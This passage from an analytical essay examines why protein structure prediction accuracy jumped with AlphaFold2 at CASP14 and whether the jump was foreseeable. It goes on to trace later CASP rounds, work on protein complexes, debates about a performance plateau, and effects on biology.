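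This failure is weak evidence of whether forecasters could predict accuracy. Nature's *After AlphaFold*, a report on the CASP15 results, describes a contest still dominated by AlphaFold's influence, with researchers building on its success. The forecasters were right that DeepMind's method would remain dominant but wrong about who would use it to compete. One failed 90% forecast isn't much evidence of poor judgement either, since one in ten such forecasts should fail.

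### Yudkowsky's forecast from 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has said he was on record as early as 2008 as expecting superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans, to solve protein folding. He recalls that some people asked how he could know the problem was solvable at all. He regards AlphaFold2 as the answer, because it succeeded while being far less capable than a superintelligence.

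AlphaFold2 is evidence against the view that the problem was intractable. Physics did not guarantee that a practical computation could find a protein's shape from sequence data, and many attempts had failed. But Yudkowsky's forecast did not specify a date, an accuracy score or how capable the system would have to be. If AlphaFold2 had scored only 60 in 2020, that would not have refuted the forecast, because only a superintelligence that tried and failed could do so. The forecast therefore did not predict the timing of the jump, which is what surprised the specialists.

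The forecast could even have misled people about the timing. It implies that superintelligence would be enough to solve the problem, but something weaker might also succeed. A reader who took it to mean that a solution required superintelligence would have expected the jump much later than it came.

Whether AlphaFold2 fulfilled the forecast also depends on what "protein folding" means. A commenter objected that AlphaFold2 relies on related sequences and so is of limited use for inventing proteins from scratch. Yudkowsky replied that it had not solved the full problem by a stricter standard, which would require starting from a desired chemical function and producing a protein that performs it in a wet, cell-like environment.

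AlQuraishi made a similar distinction after CASP14. He listed five problems that people call protein folding, from the structure of a single domain to the path a chain follows as it folds. He considered AlphaFold2 a solution to the static structure of a single protein chain when related sequences are available. He would not give a date for solving the folding path, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

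## Why did accuracy jump in 2020, and were the causes visible beforehand?

Accuracy jumped mainly because DeepMind designed a neural network that learned far more from public data than earlier methods had. An outsider in 2019 could have seen the data, the computing power and an early version of nearly every idea, but had no evidence that the ideas would work together. Published attempts at one of the most important ideas had scored poorly, and DeepMind kept its own better results private until CASP14.

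### Public data

AlphaFold2 learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*, a review from before DeepMind had released the details of its method, puts the training set at around 170,000 proteins, almost the entire archive. The actual set was smaller and older. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021), the *Nature* paper that described the method, reports training only on structures released by 30 April 2018, all of which were available to competitors at CASP13 that summer. AlphaFold2 could also look up templates released as late as May 2020, but so could every other group.

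Later structures don't seem to have added much either. OpenFold is an open-source version of AlphaFold2 that other researchers can retrain. *OpenProteinSet* describes a version trained on structures released up to December 2021, more than three and a half years after DeepMind's cut-off. On 90 CASP15 targets, this version averaged a GDT_TS of 73.8, against 74.6 for AlphaFold2. The comparison is imperfect because OpenFold's developers used DeepMind's trained network to generate part of their training data. But if a shortage of structures had been limiting AlphaFold2, the extra ones should probably have improved accuracy.

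AlQuraishi's laboratory, which helped to build OpenFold, tested more directly how much data the method needs. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold2 team, said in a June 2025 talk (*Nobel Laureate John Jumper*) that the laboratory had trained AlphaFold2's design on 1% of the available data, and that the resulting model was at least as accurate as AlphaFold1. He concluded that his team's research had been worth a hundredfold increase in data.

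One per cent of 170,000 is 1,700 structures, fewer than the 2,938 that experimentalists added to the archive in 2000 alone. This does not show that AlphaFold2 could have been built then, because the model trained on the small set matched the accuracy of AlphaFold1, not AlphaFold2. A sample of a modern archive may cover more kinds of protein than the whole archive did in 2000. AlphaFold2 also needs sequence alignments, and sequence databases were far smaller then than they are today.

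Protein sequences were plentiful by 2020. The largest database that AlphaFold2 searched, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), holds about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Many are metagenomic, meaning they come from DNA in samples of soil or seawater, not from isolated organisms. DeepMind's researchers and a collaborator built the database mostly from 2017 collections. They released it publicly, and several other CASP teams used it.

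Jumper and colleagues also reran the CASP14 targets without these sequences. Removing BFD lowered the average score by 0.4 points, and removing MGnify, another metagenomic database, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because a few targets lost 20 or more. Even if every lost point had come from the 38 difficult targets, AlphaFold2's average on them would have fallen by about 15 points (6.1 × 92 / 38), from 84.6 to roughly 70. That is still above the 66.5 of the best rival models, whose makers could use the same databases.

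The continued growth of sequence databases is also a poor explanation for the jump. AlphaFold2 gains little once an alignment has more than about 100 sequences, so doubling the databases again would have made little difference for most proteins.

All this supports the overhang explanation, in which data had accumulated for years before a method could use them properly. In 2019 anyone could count the structures and sequences, but nobody outside DeepMind could tell how much accuracy they would support, because that depends on the method. The one public hint came at CASP13, where many groups modelled T1001 accurately from an extremely shallow alignment, so their networks must have learned something general about proteins from known structures. AlQuraishi was right in 2018 that waiting for more structures would not help, but he presented this as a reason to doubt that progress would continue,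 when the existing structures were already enough.

### What was new in the network

Earlier systems, including AlphaFold1, mostly worked from statistics about pairs of alignment columns. AlphaFold2's network takes the aligned sequences themselves as input. It uses attention, a technique from language processing in which a network calculates how much each item should influence every other item. It keeps one table for the alignment and another for pairs of residues, and 48 successive blocks update each table using the other.

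The updates to the pair table are based on a geometric rule. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. So when the network updates its entry for A and C, it uses the entries for A–B and B–C. The network isn't forced to obey the rule, but this design gives it the information needed to learn it.

The last part of the network, the structure module, treats each residue as a free-floating rigid body. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place over eight rounds. It can break the links of the chain along the way, which lets every part of the protein adjust at once. The whole network then runs three more times with its own output as an extra input, which DeepMind calls recycling. Because a single network covers every step from alignment to coordinates, it can be trained end-to-end,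 meaning that training adjusts all of it to reduce the error in the final structure.

DeepMind also found ways to learn from sequences that have no known structure. During training, it hid parts of each alignment and made the network fill them in. It used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter experimental structures.

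Most of these ideas had published precedents by the end of 2019:

| Idea in AlphaFold2 | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Attention | A 2017 paper on language processing |
| Reading the alignment directly | rawMSA (2019), which passed information from the alignment to the residue pairs only once |
| End-to-end prediction of coordinates | AlQuraishi's RGN and Ingraham's NEMO, both published in 2019 |
| Filling in hidden parts of the input | BERT, a language model published in 2019 |
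| Feeding the output back in | Computer-vision systems from 2010 and 2016 |
| Attention that uses the residues' positions in space | A 2019 network for protein design, also by Ingraham and colleagues |

Anyone who followed machine learning and structure prediction in 2019 could have drawn up much of this list, but the evidence at the time counted against end-to-end prediction. AlQuraishi entered RGN at CASP13, where it did badly. On one free-modelling target, it got the overall shape about right but scored only 34 because the local details were poor. CASP's software rejected its raw predictions because their torsion angles (the angles by which the chain twists around its bonds) were physically impossible, so he had to pass them through another program first. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he says RGN and NEMO used single sequences or limited evolutionary information, which "may have been a strategic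 mistake". Several other groups tried to predict coordinates directly before CASP14, and Jumper and colleagues note that none matched traditional hand-built systems in accuracy.

### One idea or many?

DeepMind tested which parts of AlphaFold2 mattered by removing or replacing them, training the altered networks and measuring the loss of accuracy, a method called ablation. The table gives the results, along with those of two related tests, one of the sequence databases and one of steps that DeepMind could switch off at prediction time.

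| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention that uses positions in space | Loss of 2–3 GDT points |
| Recycling | A marked loss according to Jumper and colleagues, almost none according to AlQuraishi |
| Both of these | Considerable loss |
| BFD | Loss of 0.4 points |
| MGnify | Loss of 0.7 points |
| Both databases | Loss of 6.1 points |
| One of the two kinds of triangle update | Still accurate, but less so than with both |
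| Training on the network's own confident predictions | Considerable loss |
| Physics-based clean-up of the finished model | None |
| Eightfold repetition with different samples of the alignment | Little or none |

The first row surprised many specialists. Attention over positions in space makes the structure module equivariant, which means that rotating the protein rotates the predicted structure in the same way. After CASP14, many researchers thought equivariance was the main reason for AlphaFold2's accuracy. Jumper estimates that it contributed two or three of the roughly 30 points by which AlphaFold2 beat AlphaFold1. (His 30 is larger than the gain of about 20 points in CASP's best scores on difficult targets, probably because AlphaFold1 alone was less accurate than the best models from all groups combined.) It would take 10 to 15 ideas of that size to gain 30 points. Jumper credits "many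 midscale ideas" and says that just replacing the older kind of network with a transformer, the standard design based on attention, gives about the same accuracy.

Jumper made the same point in his Nobel lecture, where he answered the question "Which parts mattered?" with "All of it." The lecture slides, Jumper (2024), *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, list nine further contributions he had no time to describe, from data engineering to how the team set the network's starting weights.

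*Starting at Go* reports that the contributions of the ablated mechanisms largely sum to the whole, but the databases are a clear exception. The loss is 1.1 points in total when they are removed separately and 6.1 when they are removed together. In a July 2021 post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi reads the results for spatial attention and recycling in the same way. Either can largely make up for the loss of the other, but accuracy drops considerably when both are removed. An idea can therefore be important even if removing it causes only a small loss, because another part may do the same job.

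Even so, no single technique stands out as decisive in the ablation tests. AlQuraishi thought the method contained enough for six or seven solid machine-learning papers. A team at Facebook had independently developed one of the ideas, the task of filling in hidden parts of an alignment, at about the same time. If different groups had published the ideas one by one, accuracy would probably have risen in several smaller steps. DeepMind developed them together without publishing, so they all appeared in a single CASP round, which partly explains the size of the jump.

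### Computing power

After CASP14, DeepMind said it had trained the system on roughly 128 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) for a few weeks. The *Nature* paper gives a smaller figure for one network: 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, or about 1,400 core-days. DeepMind trained an initial network to generate the extra training data and then five final ones, so the complete system may have taken up to six times as much.

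Jumper says that one core is roughly equivalent to one GPU, the graphics processor that most laboratories use, and that the project was within the scope of academic resources. By his conversion, the 44 GPUs used for the OpenFold training run would need about 32 days to train one network. But OpenFold's developers reused DeepMind's network for the first stage because they considered training everything from scratch prohibitively expensive. Preparing the alignments also takes millions of processor hours, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. OpenFold's developers published their alignments, which spared other groups that computation.

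Failed experiments probably used more computing than the final training run. Jumper says the final run is a misleading guide to a project's computing needs, because most of the computing goes to ideas that don't work. AlQuraishi made a similar point about AlphaFold1 in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He credited about half of its improvement to a few simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering, and doubted that the team would have found the simple ideas without the people and computers to test many alternatives quickly. DeepMind hasn't published the total computing used, so the 1,408 core-days are best read as a lower limit.

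When AlQuraishi read the method paper, he found that DeepMind had largely solved its problems cleverly, where he had expected it to rely on huge computing resources that other groups lacked. For example, DeepMind trained the network mostly on cropped stretches of 256 residues, and the finished network could still predict proteins of more than 2,000. Computation grows with roughly the cube of a protein's length, so a protein of 2,048 residues takes about 512 times as much as a 256-residue stretch.

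DeepMind did use a lot of computation for its CASP14 predictions, but it gained little from it. It ran between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days on each protein, which puzzled AlQuraishi. The eightfold repetition in the table above partly explains this heavy use. Jumper and colleagues later found that accuracy was almost the same without the repetition, and that the time for a 384-residue protein on one GPU fell from 9.2 minutes to 1.1.

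In 2019 anyone could have looked up the price of 128 processors for a few weeks, but no one outside DeepMind knew that this much computing power would be enough. The available hardware also didn't change suddenly between 2018 and 2020. Computing power made the project possible, but it doesn't explain why the jump came in the 2020 round.

### The people and how they worked

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi credits AlphaFold2 first to the researchers themselves, arguing that a different group would probably have produced a different result, even within DeepMind. He ranks organisation second, ahead of money. DeepMind's researchers had each mastered at least one discipline, had few administrative duties, and could stay in the same job for years, while university laboratories constantly lose students and postdocs because training them is part of the laboratories' purpose.

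Academic researchers also need individual credit, because their careers depend on being the first name on a paper. The AlphaFold2 team's CASP14 abstract had 18 joint first authors, which would be very unusual in a university. Jumper's lecture lists 19 people for AlphaFold1 and 34 for AlphaFold2, although he says that only a small group did most of the work.

AlQuraishi also argued in 2018 that because everyone worked towards CASP, research groups guarded their discoveries until the results came out. The field therefore shared what it had learned only once every two years, whereas machine learning groups typically share results every few months. Several academic laboratories with dozens of good researchers could waste effort rediscovering the same things, while DeepMind's ten or so could exchange results constantly. He wanted groups to publish between rounds, using standard test sets such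 as his own ProteinNet.

DeepMind also had the advantage of full-time engineers. AlQuraishi wrote that academic laboratories had almost no research engineers on competitive salaries. Some of DeepMind's practices at CASP14 show what such staff can do. The team tested each software component automatically and the whole system daily to catch changes that quietly lowered accuracy. One researcher at a time, on a weekly rota, ran the predictions and checked each one in a standard notebook. Jumper and colleagues treated every weak prediction as both a problem to fix before the deadline and a research question for improving the system.

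All these advantages were visible in 2019, because AlQuraishi had already published much of the argument. People could have expected from them that DeepMind would lead, but not by how much. DeepMind had the same kind of organisation in 2018, when AlphaFold1 added only 0.8 of the gain expected between rounds. Something else had to change for a similar team to do so much better two years later. The most likely explanation is the new design, which DeepMind's way of working helped it find and refine quickly.

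### How progress looked inside DeepMind

Jumper gives a partial history of the project in his Nobel lecture. After AlphaFold1, the team spent some time predicting structures without alignments to learn how to build physics into the network, which also forced them to discard their highly tuned system. Around October 2018, they fed AlphaFold1's predicted distances into an early version of the structure module. It scored about 2 GDT points lower than AlphaFold1, but the team took the result as strong evidence that end-to-end prediction would work.

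The AlphaFold team then redesigned how the model used alignments, adding attention and training it to fill in hidden parts of them. Jumper says the new version was "almost immediately better" than their earlier work, and he credits operations that suited the scientific problem. In his 2025 talk, he describes further progress as "grinding 1% at a time".

AlphaFold2 went from 2 points below AlphaFold1 in October 2018 to about 30 points above it in summer 2020, a gain of about 32 points in roughly 20 months, or 1.6 points a month. The lecture gives a date only for the first score, so outsiders can't reconstruct the path between the two. Jumper's account suggests a quick early gain followed by many small ones. Whatever the path, CASP is held every two years, so it would have shown the whole improvement as one jump.

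The October 2018 prototype was probably the best early sign that such a jump was possible. It existed two months before AlQuraishi published his forecast, but he could not have known about it. Even someone who had seen the score might not have been impressed, since the new approach was still slightly worse than the old one. It took some judgement to see the significance of a rough first version nearly matching a system that the team had tuned for CASP13.

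Published work lagged well behind. DeepMind's main paper on AlphaFold1 came out in 2020, more than a year after that prototype. An earlier version of AlphaFold2 took part in CASP-Covid, a 2020 exercise on coronavirus proteins, but those proteins had no known structures, so outsiders would have had little to check the predictions against.

### The signals that outsiders could watch

Contact precision was the natural place to look for early signs of the next advance. It had begun to rise at CASP11, one round before free-modelling scores did. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, a review published shortly before CASP14, also attributes recent improvements in three-dimensional models directly to better predictions of contacts and distances.

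Contact precision failed as an indicator of structural accuracy in 2020, when it stayed level while structural accuracy made its largest gain. AlphaFold2 didn't need a better contact map as a separate step, because it was trained to reduce errors in the coordinates directly.

Even if contact precision had risen in 2020, it would have given little warning of the jump, because CASP publishes it at the same time as the structural scores. The last figure available beforehand, 70% in 2018, pointed to continued steady progress.

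The best sign of progress between CASP13 and CASP14 was trRosetta, which David Baker's group published in 2020. It predicted both the distances between pairs of residues and their relative orientations, and AlQuraishi describes it as very similar to AlphaFold1. It showed that an academic group could adopt DeepMind's 2018 advance and improve on it within about a year. Nothing about it suggested that a completely different design was coming. Anyone judging by published systems would therefore have expected a modest gain at CASP14, which is about what every group except DeepMind achieved.

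### How close were the other groups?

The updated trRosetta finished second at CASP14, far behind AlphaFold2. Jumper and colleagues compare median errors after excluding the worst-placed 5% of residues in each model. AlphaFold2's backbone error was 0.96 ångström, and the next best method's was 2.8. For all atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångström. Like AlphaFold2, the updated trRosetta had started to use templates as a direct input, but it still turned the alignment into predicted distances and orientations before building the structure.

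Baker's group then built RoseTTAFold, which used several ideas DeepMind had outlined at the CASP14 meeting. Its network has three tracks, for the sequences, the relationships between pairs of residues and the three-dimensional coordinates. The group posted a preprint on it before DeepMind published the method paper in July 2021, within eight months of the CASP14 results. RoseTTAFold closed much, but not all, of the gap to AlphaFold2.

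DeepMind gave only a thin outline of AlphaFold2 at CASP14. AlQuraishi complained that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", whereas after CASP13 DeepMind had explained AlphaFold1 well enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away. Researchers learned from the CASP14 talk that the new system used attention on the alignment itself, was trained end to end and refined the structure in three dimensions, and, most importantly, that this combination worked. That was enough for one strong academic group to get most of the way to AlphaFold2's accuracy in under eight months, so the main obstacle before CASP14 can't have been data or computing power. Other groups had been working in a different direction.

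As AlQuraishi points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, RoseTTAFold doesn't show how long the field would have needed without DeepMind, because its developers knew what to aim for. He thinks the fair measure of academic speed is the gain from Rosetta at CASP13 to trRosetta at CASP14, and he attributes much of even that gain to the publication of AlphaFold1.

Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi told a friend that academic researchers would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold2. The friend thought two, and AlQuraishi wondered whether he had been too harsh. After reading the method paper, he settled on at least five or six years. This is one expert's judgement, and he had already misjudged the speed of progress once. Other groups would have needed eight years at their pace between CASP13 and CASP14, but that pace is calculated from only two rounds. Both estimates assume that no other company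 would have built something similar in the meantime, although most of the ideas were public and Facebook's researchers had already developed one of them.

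## What happened to accuracy and to biology after the jump?

Accuracy on individual protein chains jumped once, in 2020. Scores rose slightly at CASP15 in 2022 and hardly at all at CASP16 in 2024, mostly because the best models were already about as accurate as the score can measure. Accuracy on protein complexes jumped at CASP15, after researchers extended AlphaFold2's approach to them. Biologists gained some 200 million predicted structures within a few years, but it is much harder to show that biological research sped up.

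### Single chains

In their overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues compare the best model any group submitted for each scoring unit in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The median GDT_TS was already above 90 in 2020. It rose slightly by 2022 and barely improved after that, even though DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had released AlphaFold3 in May 2024. The organisers attribute this to the limit set by experimental error.

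Most of the remaining progress came from having fewer bad predictions. The best single entry at CASP16 was Yang-Server, an automatic system that combined AlphaFold with carefully built alignments. For much of CASP's history, entries with human input had beaten the servers. AlphaFold3's public server and ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold2, had about the same median score, but ColabFold had a lower average because it did badly on more targets. It scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets, including three viral proteins, which often have few known relatives.

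ColabFold also gives a rough check on how far the leading groups moved. The top group's average GDT_HA was 6.9 points above ColabFold's in 2022 and 5.2 points above it in 2024, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. The narrowing may mean little, since ColabFold had been updated, but the figures don't suggest that the leaders were pulling away. More groups beat ColabFold in 2024, so the rest of the field was catching up.

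The share of units with a near-experimental model does not seem to have grown either. About a third of the units had no model above 90 at CASP14, and 39% (21 of the 54 in the organisers' comparison) fell short of 90 at CASP16. This probably doesn't mean that accuracy fell, because 42 of those 54 units were complete chains, and large proteins are harder to predict than the pieces assessors used to cut them into.

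Most groups that described their methods used AlphaFold2, and nearly half used AlphaFold3. Groups that used either did better than groups that used neither, and groups that built their own alignments did better still, though the differences were small. No group dominated as DeepMind had in 2020, and each came within half a GDT_HA point of the best model on only about 20% of the units.

### What still fails

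The assessors found no unit in CASP16 for which every group predicted the wrong fold. Even where most groups scored below 60, the best model had the overall shape right. The remaining errors are more specific:

| Target | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| T1207-D1 | The target is a fragment of a longer viral protein, and very few models were right. The fragment may change shape once it is cut out. |
| T1267s1-D1 | Part of the chain takes its shape from contact with other chains, so a group had to model the whole complex correctly. |
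| T1228-D3 | The models made the helices and strands more regular than they are. |
| T1228-D4 | The chain has an irregular local structure that the models missed. |
| T1226-D1 | The models turned a flexible loop into a helix. |

The last of these may not be an error. T1226-D1 was the round's only NMR target with a single-chain score, and NMR structures tend to be more flexible than others. The assessors suspect that the predicted helix is a real alternative shape, but nobody has tested this yet. The experimental structures of T1226-D1 and another low-scoring target, T1220s1-D1, also did badly on a check of basic chemical rules. For three other targets, the assessor of cryo-electron microscopy data used the models to suggest improvements to the experimental structure. Some of the gap between model and experiment therefore comes from flaws in the experimental structures.

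Size had the largest effect on accuracy. Of the 21 units without a model that reached a GDT_TS of 90, only three came from proteins of fewer than 500 residues, and one of these was an NMR structure. The assessors attribute much of this to GDT_TS, which compares the whole protein at once, so a small error in one place shifts everything beyond it. If the angle between two halves of a model is off by five degrees, residues 60 ångströms from the hinge are about 5 ångströms out of place. Those residues then count only at the 8-ångström cut-off, even if each half is perfect.

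The assessors found that accuracy rose with alignment depth, but the organisers call the effect minor and point out that CASP16 had very few shallow alignments to test it. Membrane proteins, once thought especially difficult, were predicted as accurately as other proteins over the last three rounds, though that finding is based on 15 units.

Groups were also still poor at recognising their own best models. CASP16 tested this by giving every group about 8,000 ready-made models for most targets and asking them to pick the best. This helped some of the weaker groups but generally did not produce better results.

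### The second jump, on complexes

Many proteins work only when several chains fit together into a complex. CASP scores such models mainly with the interface contact score, which is the F-score from contact prediction applied to the contacts between chains. It combines precision with recall, the share of real contacts that the model found:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true interface has 50 contacts and a model predicts 40, of which 30 are real, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its score is 0.67.

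This score almost doubled between CASP14 and CASP15, and a separate measure of the complex's overall shape rose by a third, according to CASP's website. Before then, groups usually modelled a complex well only when they could copy a known structure of the whole complex. The organisers attribute the gain directly to AlphaFold methods. DeepMind itself probably did not enter, although forecasters on Metaculus had expected it to.

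The second jump, in predicting protein complexes, needed surprisingly little new science. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), Carlos Outeiral, a protein-structure researcher who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper before publication, describes how it began. Within days of the code's release, users found that they could make AlphaFold2 predict the structure of a pair of proteins by joining the two sequences with a large gap or a flexible linker. The network had learned to use coevolution (the tendency of touching residues to mutate together) between chains as well as within one. DeepMind soon released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for complexes.

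Progress on complexes then slowed too. The interface score rose again at CASP16, to an average of about 0.8 over 40 targets, but the gain was smaller, and the assessor thought slightly easier targets explained part of it. The organisers don't know the highest score that experimental error allows, but they think it is probably above 0.8, so this limit is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown here than for single chains.

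| Round | Single chains | Complexes |
|---|---|---|
| CASP14 (2020) | Median GDT_TS above 90 | Good models mainly where a template existed |
| CASP15 (2022) | Small gain | Interface score almost doubled |
| CASP16 (2024) | Almost no gain, but fewer poor models | Smaller gain, partly from easier targets |

Antibodies bound to their targets remained the hardest complexes to predict. The organisers think this is because the two partners have not evolved together, so there is no coevolution to detect. One group did well on them in 2022 by generating very many models with varied settings. In 2024 another group combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based program for fitting molecules together, but scores were still poor on three of the eight targets.

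The 2020 advance extended only partly to other molecules. CASP16 included 42 targets made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that, like proteins, folds into complicated shapes. Almost all the models of these targets were poor unless a related structure was known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Deep learning was substantially better than older methods at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, which matters most for drug design, but the targets were relatively easy and the models often fell short of experimental accuracy.

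### The plateau and CASP17

When CASP's organisers asked laboratories for new targets in 2026, they wrote that the CASP16 results "suggest a performance plateau in some key areas". They listed problems where deep learning had not yet succeeded, including antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA, and proteins that move between several shapes. They were therefore less concerned with ordinary single chains, where they had already attributed the plateau to a ceiling on accuracy, than with problems that still had much room for improvement.

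The organizers also changed what the contest tests. As a rule of thumb, they told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold3 can model well is probably not worth submitting. Single proteins now belong to a category for difficult targets, such as very large proteins and those with few known relatives. This helps find weaknesses, but it means CASP is no longer useful as a continuous record of accuracy on typical proteins. If the average single-chain score falls at CASP17, the choice of targets could explain the whole fall.

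Groups finished submitting models for CASP17 in September 2026, and CASP scheduled its conference in Rome for around 30 November. The first published results are rankings. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a Xinhua article, reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains and antibody complexes. The article relies on information from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the team.

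It gives no accuracy scores, so it can't show whether the plateau has ended. The winning team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their models, much as the leading groups did at CASP16. The assessors' papers on CASP16 appeared from August 2025 onwards, so a full assessment of CASP17 may not be available until well into 2027.

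### Has progress slowed despite more money?

Outeiral argues that progress since AlphaFold2 has been marginal, although investors have put vastly more money into the field. He expected later improvements to far surpass the original breakthrough, as they did after the transistor. He rejects the two usual explanations, that there is too little data or too little computing power. The Protein Data Bank has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to roughly 240,000, many of them near-duplicates, but he thinks companies with so much money could overcome a shortage of data. He estimates that training AlphaFold2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices, so he doesn't blame computing power either.

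His own explanation is that the method has exhausted the signal from coevolution. That signal is strongest within a single protein, weaker between proteins, weaker still between proteins and DNA, and absent between a protein and a drug, because a drug has no evolutionary history and so no related sequences to align.

He cites a test of four systems, including AlphaFold3, on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. The testers replaced every residue in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. All four systems still put ATP exactly where it had been. When the testers filled the pocket with bulky residues instead, the systems still put ATP there despite severe clashes between atoms. The models seem to have memorized where ATP usually sits without determining whether it could bind.

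CASP's results support part of this argument. Accuracy was highest for single chains, lower for complexes, and poor for some antibodies, which is the order expected from coevolution. But the flat single-chain scores are weak evidence of a slowdown, because even a much better method could hardly have raised them. Accuracy on complexes nearly doubled in 2022, two years after AlphaFold2, so the slowdown can only have begun after that. This leaves one interval between CASP rounds, from 2022 to 2024, in which to observe it.

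The organisers also explain the RNA results differently from him. They think the main problem is that the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, too few for the networks to learn from. The effects of coevolution and training data are hard to separate, because the kinds of molecule with a weak evolutionary signal often have few known structures too. Deep learning's lead over older methods on drug-like molecules is hard to explain with a strict version of his theory, although he could reply that coevolution helps the networks find the binding site on the protein.

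There is some direct evidence that more data improves predictions for drugs. According to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, a summary of a report in Nature, a group of drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart of AlphaFold3, on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures. The resulting model did much better than those trained on public data, though the summary gives no figures. This is consistent with the small number of public structures that show proteins bound to drug-like molecules. More data may help a great deal with drugs but hardly at all with single chains, since several more years of public structures did not improve single-chain predictions in the earlier OpenFold result.

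Outeiral partly agrees, since he predicts that new experimental data will become more important, but he doubts whether data alone explains the slowdown.

The newest system, IsoDDE, may be the best evidence against Outeiral. Isomorphic Labs announced this drug-design system in February 2026 and says it more than doubles AlphaFold3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. Outeiral accepts the rough size of the gain but calls the system "AlphaFold 3.5" and an incremental improvement. That seems harsh, given that a near-doubling of the interface score at CASP15 counted as enormous progress. He has better grounds for caution about the evidence, because the company chose the comparison and has published little about how the system works, and much of the gain may come from private data. Predictions for a blind contest would be more convincing.

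His comparison between money and results is weaker than it looks. Isomorphic Labs raised its first outside money, $600 million, in March 2025, after CASP16. It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026, three months after announcing IsoDDE, and $5 billion that November, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. Most of this money therefore can't have affected any of the results he discusses. It also pays for the company's drug programmes as well as better predictions. His $80,000 covers only training, whereas Jumper has said most of a project's computing goes to ideas that don't work.

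Google DeepMind has broken up the team behind the 2020 jump. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Scientific American, August 2026) that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. If AlQuraishi was right that the people and their way of working mattered more than money, the breakup could slow progress more than any lack of funds would.

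Most likely, single-chain prediction is nearly finished and the method spread quickly to the related problem where coevolution also helps. Progress on the remaining problems has been slower and more uneven, though only one round of blind tests supports this, and the strongest claims to the contrary come from a company testing its own product.

### Did biology jump too?

Access to protein structures expanded very quickly. Outeiral writes that finding a structure often took years and millions of dollars, while a usable prediction now takes a few hours and a few dollars. DeepMind's public database holds nearly 215 million predicted structures from more than a million organisms, about 900 times as many as the Protein Data Bank. A collaboration that includes DeepMind and the chip company NVIDIA has since added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes, according to The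 Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

AlphaFold2 helped experimentalists even before its release. During CASP14, its models helped laboratories solve four structures and revealed a local error in the experimental structure of another target. The organisers later found that other groups' models would also have worked in some of these cases.

The clearest sudden practical gain was in protein design, where researchers invent proteins that don't exist in nature. A computer can propose hundreds of candidates in an afternoon, but making and testing them takes months. AlphaFold2 let designers first check whether each proposed sequence was likely to fold into the intended shape and discard many that weren't. Outeiral says this raised the success rate about tenfold within months.

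The gain is surprising under his own theory, because a designed protein has no evolutionary relatives and so no coevolution. He suggests that predicting a structure means searching through possible shapes and judging which is most stable, and that coevolution mainly helps with the search. Designers choose simple, well-behaved shapes that are easy to find, so AlphaFold2 only has to judge them, which it seems to do well.

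Antibody design changed later but almost as quickly. Outeiral describes the first attempt with generative AI, in 2023, as a failure. About two years later, four companies separately reported designing antibodies from scratch, with success rates close to 10% in their own tests.

Protein structure prediction went from unsolved to nearly solved in two years, but the drugs that depend on it still have to go through the same slow stages of development as before. Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 but had not disclosed a drug in clinical trials. This is not a sign of failure, because drug development normally takes many years.

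The number of experimental structures shows no obvious jump either. The Protein Data Bank has gained about 100,000 structures since 2018, or roughly 12,500 a year, by Outeiral's rounded totals. The Metaculus essay on CASP gives 15,436 new structures for 2020. The two sources may count differently, and the totals are too rough to show a change of 10 or 20%, though they would probably show a doubling.

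Use of AlphaFold2 among experimentalists spread quickly. According to a 2026 preprint on Protein Data Bank depositions, 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024, three years after the method became public, are linked to papers that cite AlphaFold2. But a citation doesn't show how the researchers used AlphaFold2, if at all. They may have used it to solve the structure, compared their result with its prediction, or cited it as background.

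Even if every citation meant real use, the figure would not measure how many structures exist because of AlphaFold2. If laboratories would have solved all the citing structures anyway, AlphaFold2 added nothing to the total. If they would have solved none of them, it added 20.5 structures for every 79.5 others, an increase of about 26%. Both limits assume that AlphaFold2 had no effect on the other structures. It may also have reduced the total, because some laboratories will have skipped an experiment when the prediction was good enough, and the archive has no record of structures that nobody solved.

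Getting closer to cause requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and every available comparison has a weakness:

| Comparison | What it can show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
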